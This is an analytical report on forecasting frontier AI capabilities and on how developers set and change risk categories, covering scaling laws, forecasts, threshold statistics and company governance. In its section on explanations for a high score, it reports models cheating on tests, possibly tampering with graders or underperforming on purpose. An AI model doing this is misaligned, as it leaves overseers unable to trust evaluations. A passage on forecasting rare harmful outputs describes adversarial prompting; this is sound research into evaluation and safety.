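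### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests are a common way to measure a model's scientific knowledge, but their scores are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) investigates why, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

To score a multiple-choice question, testers divide the probability the model gives the correct answer by the total probability it gives all the available answers. The model gets the point if the correct answer has the largest share.

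On a question with one correct and one wrong answer, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 2 percent and the wrong answer 1 percent. The correct answer has two thirds of the total, so the model gets the point. A larger model might give them 4 and 5 percent. The correct answer's probability has doubled, but its share of the total has fallen to 44 percent, so the larger model doesn't get the point.

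Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely models' results on each question followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the answer choices, that share fell to about 40 percent. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

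To predict a multiple-choice score, a forecaster therefore has to predict how much probability the model will assign to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. This may be especially hard on a well-designed test, because a model that learns more biology may assign more probability to both the correct answer and a convincing wrong one.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues published a list of emergent abilities, which suggested that larger models might acquire abilities that researchers could not predict from smaller ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these sudden improvements come from the way researchers score the tests.

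Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and counts only if all ten are correct. A model that gets each token right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent per token it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent about 60 percent of the time. Steady improvement in per-token accuracy can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions.

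Snell and colleagues found that this explains some jumps but not all of them. In their 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the Brier score, a smoother measure that gives partial credit, didn't make multiple-choice results predictable.

The all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one for a safety team, because an attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to break into a computer has not broken in. Knowing that a model is gradually improving at the steps helps only if someone has identified them and can measure each one. Both sides can therefore be right about the same model, since its skills may grow gradually while its ability to complete an attack appears suddenly.

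The practical disagreement is over whether forecasters can find the gradual measure before the jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that researchers can't yet determine whether new methods will make these jumps easier to forecast. For example, it notes that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. That jump came from a new way of using the models, so a forecaster who looked only at size or compute would have missed it.

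### Giving small models hints

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for extracting information from models that fail a test completely. The researchers gave models part of a correct solution and measured how their scores changed with the size of the hint. Some hints were the first part of the solution, and others were the whole solution with random words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token.

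Scores rose smoothly as the hints grew, even for models that scored close to zero without them. A bigger hint had much the same effect as more training compute. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ operations needs to see 60 percent of the solution to reach a score of 30, and one trained with 10²¹ needs 45 percent. Each tenfold increase in compute then reduces the hint needed by 15 percentage points, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations should reach the same score without a hint.

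The researchers describe this trade with a single formula. Leaving out the constants for the lowest and highest possible scores, it is

score = σ(β₁ log *C* + β₂*H* + β₃)

where *H* is the size of the hint, the β's are fitted constants, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) is an S-curve. To forecast an ordinary score, they set *H* to zero.

A model trained with 10²³ operations scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K. A forecast with hints, based on Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, was within 3 points of that score. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same smaller models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the comparison, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, the ordinary method predicted almost 100 percent on a competition math test for a model that scored 12 percent, while the forecast with hints was off by 3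 points.

These are the most encouraging results so far for abilities that small models lack. But the Delphi forecasts depended on training several small models at each level of compute. When most levels had only the original run, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Delphi was also the only one of the five model families built specifically for studying scaling.

Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try hints on safety tests but consider this a worthwhile next step. Someone would first have to write out solutions to the dangerous tasks, but hints could then save a lot of money. One attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. In the researchers' experiments on math and exam questions, one attempt per problem with a hint ranked similar models about as well as five or six without.

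### Forecasts from public models

Few outsiders can afford to train their own series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used existing public models instead. As Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, the researchers collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks and calculate the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It accounts for about 80 percent of the variation, so they can treat it as a rough measure of general ability. They then fit an S-curve that predicts the score on a particular task from this measure.

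The method can't forecast a new model family until someone has tested some of its models. It can also miss a model's unusual skill at one dangerous task, which would fall within the other 20 percent of the variation.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what the best models can achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 7,000 checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate a performance boundary that only a small share of models should exceed. To check it, they fitted the boundary to earlier models and counted how many later ones exceeded it. On four of six benchmarks, this share was within 2 percentage points of what they expected. In math, however, the boundary kept moving upward, so the same amount of compute produced more ability over time. A company that relied on an old boundary would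 have underestimated new models in math, where methods were improving fastest.

### Forecasts for agents

Developers often keep a model's training compute secret, so Pimpale and colleagues used release dates, which are public, to forecast how well agents would do. They first extended the trend in the best models' Elo ratings, which come from a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. They then fitted an S-curve that predicts benchmark score from Elo rating.

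To choose a method, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each method to the older models and predicted the scores of the newer ones. Predicting scores directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 points. Adding the Elo rating as an intermediate step reduced this to 9.5, and using the first principal component instead reduced it to 8.2. They chose Elo because ratings were available for almost all frontier models. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so these figures offer little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

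The forecast also depended on the scaffold. With a simple one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while the best public scaffold reached 62 percent. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that in January 2026 simple agents would score 54 percent and the best agents 87 percent.

Other forecasters extend a trend in the length of tasks that agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If agents succeed half the time at one-hour tasks and this length doubles every six months, they should succeed half the time at 16-hour tasks after two years. Forecasters can also follow an index that combines many benchmarks. Such an index remains useful after the best models have reached the top of any single benchmark. Both measures are general, so they could miss unusually fast progress in one dangerous area.

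### Human forecasters

People can take into account things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey that asked 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025 what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts for 2025 with what happened.

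The table compares the survey with the January 2026 forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, using their forecast for the best agents where they made one. Cybench contains professional hacking challenges, OSWorld contains simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath contains very hard math problems. RE-Bench measures skill at machine-learning research, and a score of 1 matches an expert baseline.

| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Forecast by Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
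|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The comparison is rough because the final scores came from different scaffolds, and the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. Even so, the survey did well. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for models that use more computing time to reason. They had expected agents to match the RE-Bench expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents matched it about a year before the central estimate. The interval included the correct date, but it spanned almost eight years, and a company could hardly plan its security around a range that wide.

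The survey's success on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open. By the end of 2024, o3's score of 24 percent had already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts, which raised the overall median to 40 percent.

Both groups of forecasters made their largest errors on Cybench, the benchmark most closely related to a dangerous ability. One reason was that the survey gave 35 percent as the best existing score, although the American government's AI safety institute had already measured 45 percent. Epoch AI also found that many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores.

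The errors go in both directions, so a company couldn't have corrected for them by raising or lowering every forecast. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

### Forecasting rare behavior

A finished model may behave well in a thousand tests and still do something harmful when users send it billions of prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small samples. They estimated the probability, however small, that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, and studied how the highest probabilities grew as they added prompts.

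If *q*(*n*) is the success probability of the most dangerous prompt one would expect to find among *n* prompts, then −log *q*(*n*) falls roughly as a power of *n*. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval has the same form, with compute in place of the number of prompts. If the worst of 10 prompts typically succeeds once in a million attempts and the worst of 100 succeeds once in 10,000, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log *q* by two thirds. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then succeed about 1.7 percent of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 6.5 percent.

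The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Such forecasts are useful as a warning, but the range is wide. A forecast of 1 percent would be within a factor of ten if the true value were anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent. To save computation, in most experiments the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword rather than of useful instructions in general.

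The method also assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts. Attackers can make this assumption false by changing their prompts after seeing what fails. The forecast is for a model that already exists, so it can help a company judge how well that model's refusals will hold up, but it gives no information about what the next model will be able to do.

### What developers promise and publish

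In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI called accurate forecasts important for safety. It planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs and hoped others in the field would adopt the same goal. That December, in its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop, to give itself time to prepare safety and security measures. Its Preparedness team would make the forecasts and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 version, forecasts help determine whether OpenAI tests a model during development, which makes their accuracy more important.

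Anthropic consulted expert forecasters when it chose which capabilities to include in version 2.2 of its policy. The policy also required a kind of forecast for each model that needed thorough testing. To keep a model under the existing safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

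That is a cautious rule, but it is hard to tell afterwards whether the forecast was right. "Unlikely" could mean a probability of 5 percent or 30 percent. If someone later found a method that took the model past the threshold, Anthropic could reasonably call the method a surprising advance, and the original judgment would not be proven wrong.

Forecasts in words have a similar problem with dates. In early 2025, as Binksmith and colleagues report, OpenAI wrote in the system card for its Deep Research agent that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It expected them to cross its High threshold "in the near future". They did so that year, but OpenAI had given no probability or deadline, so the forecast would have looked just as accurate if they had crossed it a year later.

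Respondents to the 2025 survey estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk assessment in each of the four areas of its 2023 framework by the end of the year. The median estimate was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy, 40 percent for persuasion, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Epoch AI counted three of these as having happened, including the one respondents had thought least likely. Many had doubted that models would invent new kinds of threats or give meaningful help to people with only basic training, the two ways to reach High. Nobody could settle the question about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that area from its framework in April 2025.

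One can score the three remaining forecasts by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for an event that happened) and averaging the results, with lower scores being better. The median respondent scored 0.26, and someone who answered 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill, and the answer to one of them is open to dispute. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to have no clear answer, because OpenAI had redefined the area. Epoch AI later resolved it as a yes.

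Forecasts of dangerous abilities will remain hard to check as long as companies can change the definitions and keep their predictions private. A company could fix most of this problem by choosing a test before training starts, fixing the tools and computing time, and recording a probability for each range of scores. It could keep the record private during training and then publish it in the system card. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast came close to this in 2023, but for harmless programming problems. Cybench is the best available check on forecasts of something nearer to a dangerous ability, and the forecasts there were 16 and 20 points too low.

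## Judging a result that exceeds the forecast

When a model does better than its developer predicted, the developer learns that the forecast was wrong, but not whether the model is dangerous. The forecast may have been so low that even a harmless model could beat it. A model that scores exactly as predicted can still be dangerous, because the developer may have predicted a dangerous level of capability.

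### Three comparisons

A developer can compare a test score with the forecast or with an indicative threshold, a score it chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. It can also compare all its evidence with the capability threshold itself. People often confuse these three comparisons.

Suppose the indicative threshold on a hacking test is 60 percent. One model is forecast to score 35 percent and scores 50, which is a big surprise but still below the threshold. Another is forecast to score 65 percent and does. The second model needs a closer look because it has crossed the threshold, but a developer that investigated only surprises would overlook it.

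Even then, the score doesn't determine the model's risk category. The capability threshold describes an ability, such as automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, and experts might find that the second model solves short puzzles but fails in a realistic network. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold but can't establish that it has.

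Scores for general ability are even weaker evidence about a specific threshold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the six met the standard Epoch set for an employee, even though they included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

If a model scores 15 points above its forecast, the developer has reason to doubt its other forecasts, including those it used to decide when to test next.

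### How far ahead of the trend?

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale by combining their results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in early September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released about 67 days later on 9 November, scored 174. The record rose by 5 points, compared with an expected rise of about 2.6 points at 14 points a year (14 × 67/365).

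That makes progress look almost twice as fast as expected, but Astra was itself ahead of the trend. Epoch's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, had reached only 165.3 by 3 September. The table shows how far the result exceeds the forecast from each starting point.

| Starting point | Expected score on 9 November | Amount by which Fable 5.2 exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (169) | 171.6 | 2.4 |
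| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 168.4 | 5.6 |
| Epoch's fitted trend line | 167.9 | 6.1 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | 166.9 | 7.1 |

Fable 5.2 arrived about two months early measured from Astra and about five months early measured from the trend line. The trend line is the better baseline for judging whether progress has sped up, because it doesn't depend on one model's score. A company that had already updated its forecast after Astra would reasonably use the two-month figure.

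The scores also contain measurement error. Epoch's 90 percent intervals for leading models extend roughly 3 points either way. If the errors for Astra and Fable 5.2 are independent, the margin for the difference between their scores is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The 90 percent interval for the true gain then runs from 0.8 to 9.2 points, which includes the expected 2.6. This calculation is rough because the two scores share many benchmarks, so their errors are probably related.

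Revisions to scores can also matter. An earlier Epoch AI analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0, and the later one gave it 162.5. This 1.5-point revision is more than half the gain expected between Astra and Fable 5.2.

Epoch also calculates a 90 percent prediction interval for the next record-setting model, which allows for uncertainty in the trend line and the usual scatter around it. The interval for 3 September was 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra's score was well inside it. The interval for 12 November was 164.5 to 174.1, and Fable 5.2's score was just below the upper limit. If the old trend still held, a score that high would occur about one time in twenty.

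Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the jump notable but cautioned that it was "just one data point". Both points seem right, since Fable 5.2 was probably ahead of the old trend but one score is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

### What a run of failures can rule out

To keep a model in a lower risk category, testers need to show that it is below the capability threshold. Suppose they give it 20 independent tasks that represent the dangerous ability well, and it fails all of them. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

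*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model that never succeeded could therefore still have a true success rate as high as about 14 percent. If it had succeeded once, that upper limit would be about 22 percent. To bring the limit below 1 percent, testers would need to see 299 attempts, all failures.

The tasks must also be independent. If the 20 tasks are four problems with five versions each, and a model that fails one version fails them all, the testers have only four independent results, and the limit rises to 53 percent.

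A confidence limit isn't the probability that the model is dangerous. To estimate that, testers also need to consider what they believed beforehand. Suppose they thought there was a 30 percent chance that the model had the dangerous ability, in which case it would succeed on 10 percent of tasks. Without the ability, it would never succeed. A model with the ability would fail 20 times in a row about 12 percent of the time, so the probability after the test is

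0.30 × 0.12 / (0.30 × 0.12 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.05

The failures are reassuring because they lower the probability from 30 to 5 percent. Whether 5 percent is low enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### Acting before proof

Adding safeguards to a harmless model wastes money and may make it refuse legitimate requests from scientists and security workers, but if a developer fails to protect a dangerous model, people may die. Because the second mistake is so much worse, the developer shouldn't wait to add safeguards until the model is probably dangerous.

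Let *S* be the cost of the safeguards, *H* the expected harm from a dangerous model without them, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. If the safeguards would prevent all the harm, they are worth adding when *pH* > *S*, or *p* > *S*/*H*. If the harm is 50 times the cost, the developer should add them at any probability above 2 percent. The model that failed all 20 tasks would still need safeguards, because its probability of being dangerous is 5 percent. Under the same assumptions, it would take 29 straight failures to bring that probability below 2 percent. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm, the threshold would rise to 4 percent.

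No company can measure *H* or *p* accurately, so it can't decide by the formula alone. With guesses this uncertain, an extremely cautious company could justify putting every new model in the highest category, and the categories would no longer distinguish between models. But the formula does show why "we have no proof that the model is dangerous" is a poor argument when the possible harm is very large.

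Similarly, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before making a formal decision. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as did OpenAI with Astra in August 2026. Both took precautions because they couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.

### Other explanations for a high score

Before concluding that a model is more capable than expected, testers should check whether something else raised the score. Even if they can explain the gap between score and forecast, the model may be just as dangerous.

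The model may have seen the test questions during training, which is called contamination. A model that can solve half the questions, and has memorized the answers to a random fifth of the whole test, will score about 60 percent. Testers can check for contamination by writing new questions of similar difficulty and comparing the scores. A contaminated test overstates the model's reasoning ability, but the model may still be dangerous. If it has memorized a working laboratory procedure, it can pass that procedure on to a novice.

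A better scaffold can also raise a score. If the forecast assumed a simple scaffold and the testers used an advanced one, they should run the previous model with the advanced scaffold too. If the previous model scores 40 percent with the simple scaffold and 55 percent with the advanced one, and the new model scores 60 percent with the advanced one, only 5 of the 20 extra points come from the change of model. The forecasters may have been nearly right about the model, but attackers can use advanced scaffolds too, so testers should still judge the danger by the full 60 percent.

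A grading error may explain the high score. If the grader wrongly passes 5 percent of failed attempts, a model with no ability will score 5 percent. That error is small on a test where models usually score 70 percent, but it can cause a false alarm on a test where a single success would be worrying. Testers should therefore read the attempts that the grader passed, especially the first ones.

Models can also cheat on tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating. The same review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. A model that tampers with its grader hasn't solved the task, but its success at tampering may be worrying for a different reason.

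Sometimes it isn't clear which model produced the score. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the education company DeepLearning.AI explains that some requests to Claude Fable 5 triggered safeguards that passed the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened on about 8 percent of tasks in a general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Evaluators who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal instead, and could count it as a failure or give the task to the older model. Either choice may be reasonable, but comparing the result with a forecast is misleading unless both treat refusals the same way.

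### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure their progress. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Saturation usually hides an unexpected gain in ability rather than creating a false appearance of one. It also removes the developer's easiest way to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, because a low score on an easy test is good evidence that the model lacks a harder, dangerous ability, but a perfect score doesn't show whether the model has it. The developer can write a harder test, but testers would need to run older models on it before they could compare a new score with a trend.

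### OpenAI's automated tests and deeper studies

OpenAI divides its capability evaluations into "Scalable Evaluations" and "Deep Dives". Scalable evaluations are automated tests with indicative thresholds, and OpenAI runs them on every model covered by the framework before deployment. In biology, they cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about fixing problems in laboratory processes.

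Deep dives are slower and more varied. Experts may try to get dangerous help from the model, outside organizations may test it, or researchers may run studies in a biology laboratory.

Staff put the automated results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how people interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group then has three main options. It can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards. It can also decide that the model hasn't crossed, if the scores are below the indicative thresholds, and recommend no further action, or it can ask for a deep dive. The framework describes the decision as a "holistic judgment" that considers how reliable the tests are.

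OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and high recall (the share of dangerous models that set off an alarm). Lowering an indicative threshold catches more dangerous models but usually causes more false alarms. Because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, it makes sense to set a low threshold for the automated alarm and use deep dives to find the false alarms.

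This works only if the alarm is set low enough. Automated scores give only a lower bound on a model's ability, yet the group can clear a model on them alone. A company that studied only the models that set off an alarm would find its false alarms but not the dangerous models it had missed. OpenAI's framework calls for periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, and some should examine models that scored below the indicative thresholds.

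### Anthropic's comparison with the trend

For most dangerous abilities, a model can exceed the trend without crossing a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because it depends partly on the trend. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

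Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. A sustained rate must cover at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling.

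Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each ordinarily triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. Anthropic notes that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

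On Epoch's index, a doubling would mean about 28 points a year. The rise from Astra to Fable 5.2 works out to about 27 points a year, but given the rough margin of error described earlier, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 50.

Anthropic uses its own version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on this version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

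We can neither confirm nor rule out a doubling from these figures. The cause is also uncertain. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

METR's contribution to a system card also relied heavily on trends and on information from the developer. METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 using the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, the record of earlier models, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own and called the assessment preliminary. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

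### Judgement in place of measurement

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic still judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

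The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent. Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of another threshold or had changed their minds. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

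METR also criticized the survey's wording. Anthropic told employees in the opening lines that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and it put the key question under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the results. METR added that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing researchers, for instance by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

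METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported this, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, but its published evidence was too weak to support it.

By August, the evidence was harder to interpret. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its next Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast. It kept the risk from automated research at "low", though ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company was less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had saturated.

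Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version of its risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

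Under the February report, if Anthropic became less confident that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, it would have to make its Risk Reports more comprehensive. That is a weaker consequence than under Anthropic's old policy, which treated a model as over the threshold unless the company could rule that out.

Critics object that a company relying on its own judgment can hold to its opinion despite almost any inconvenient result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), complains that Anthropic essentially concedes some of his objections in its August report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. A company with a fixed test-score threshold would at least have to explain why it was disregarding a score that crossed it.

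Anthropic replies that it can't yet specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it relies on detailed arguments that it can adapt as models and tests change. It acknowledges that companies may disagree about what makes a good argument and thinks that outside bodies should ultimately decide. Until then, it plans to seek public reviews from independent experts. It requires such a review if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need.

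This is a reasonable defense of using judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure, and a fixed alarm threshold on a saturated test would be useless. But the need for judgment doesn't excuse a poorly designed survey. METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option such as "<1%", all of which Anthropic could adopt without developing a better benchmark.

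Outside review also helps the public less when the reviewers can't publish their reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Before its next assessment, Anthropic could publish how it will calculate the rate of progress and what it will do if the margin of error includes a doubling, without revealing that information.

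## How a risk category is changed, and by whom

A model's risk category changes only when someone at the company decides that the test results are strong enough evidence. In most cases, that person also decides whether to release the model.

### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group starts with the Capabilities Report. If it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it also needs a Safeguards Report. That report lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes.

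The group only advises, and OpenAI's CEO or someone the CEO designates makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

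Suppose the group recommends High for a model a week before launch and the CEO rejects the recommendation. Only the board can then overrule the CEO and stop the launch. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, and can report a suspected breach of the framework.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that OpenAI will do whatever its leaders want. It predicts that objections from the advisory group or the board would fail. The written rules can't confirm or refute this, because they give the board formal power, but the value of that power depends on whether directors would use it against the CEO.

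The decision also depends on who prepares the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The advisory group works from a report written by staff, so the decision could suffer if those staff lost some of their independence.

Outside checks are optional. In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified independent auditors would check its results. Under the 2025 version, it works with outside testers if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. The critique calls the newer commitment weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

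### Who decides at the other companies

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model needed stronger protections. They reported their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. These powers don't let the trust overrule the company's conclusion.

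Under Google's February 2025 framework, internal councils had the main role. They reviewed and approved a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision after reading the assessments.

| Company | Who gathers the evidence | Who decides | Who can object | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
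| OpenAI | Staff, plus outside testers if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it | The CEO or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board, which can reverse a decision; employees, through an internal channel | Test results, reasons for release, and safeguards for models above High |
| Anthropic | Staff and outside testers | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust; employees, through an internal channel | Risk Reports and system cards, with redactions |
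| Google | Staff and some outside testers | Internal councils, which approve the response plan | The same councils | Model cards and summaries of assessments |
| Microsoft | Staff and some outside experts | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Employees, through an internal channel | Information about a model's abilities and limits |

Under these policies, nobody outside a company can change the category of its models. OpenAI's board has the clearest written power to reverse a decision. Anthropic's trust is the most independent body in the table, but its powers mostly concern review.

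### Treating a model as over the threshold

A company often can't tell from its tests whether a model is above or below a threshold. Under precautionary classification, the company treats such a model as above the threshold.

Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its policy required stronger protections for any model that it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such rule. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes precautionary classification as something it has done "out of an abundance of caution". A company can abandon a practice that its policy doesn't require without changing the policy, so outsiders may not notice.

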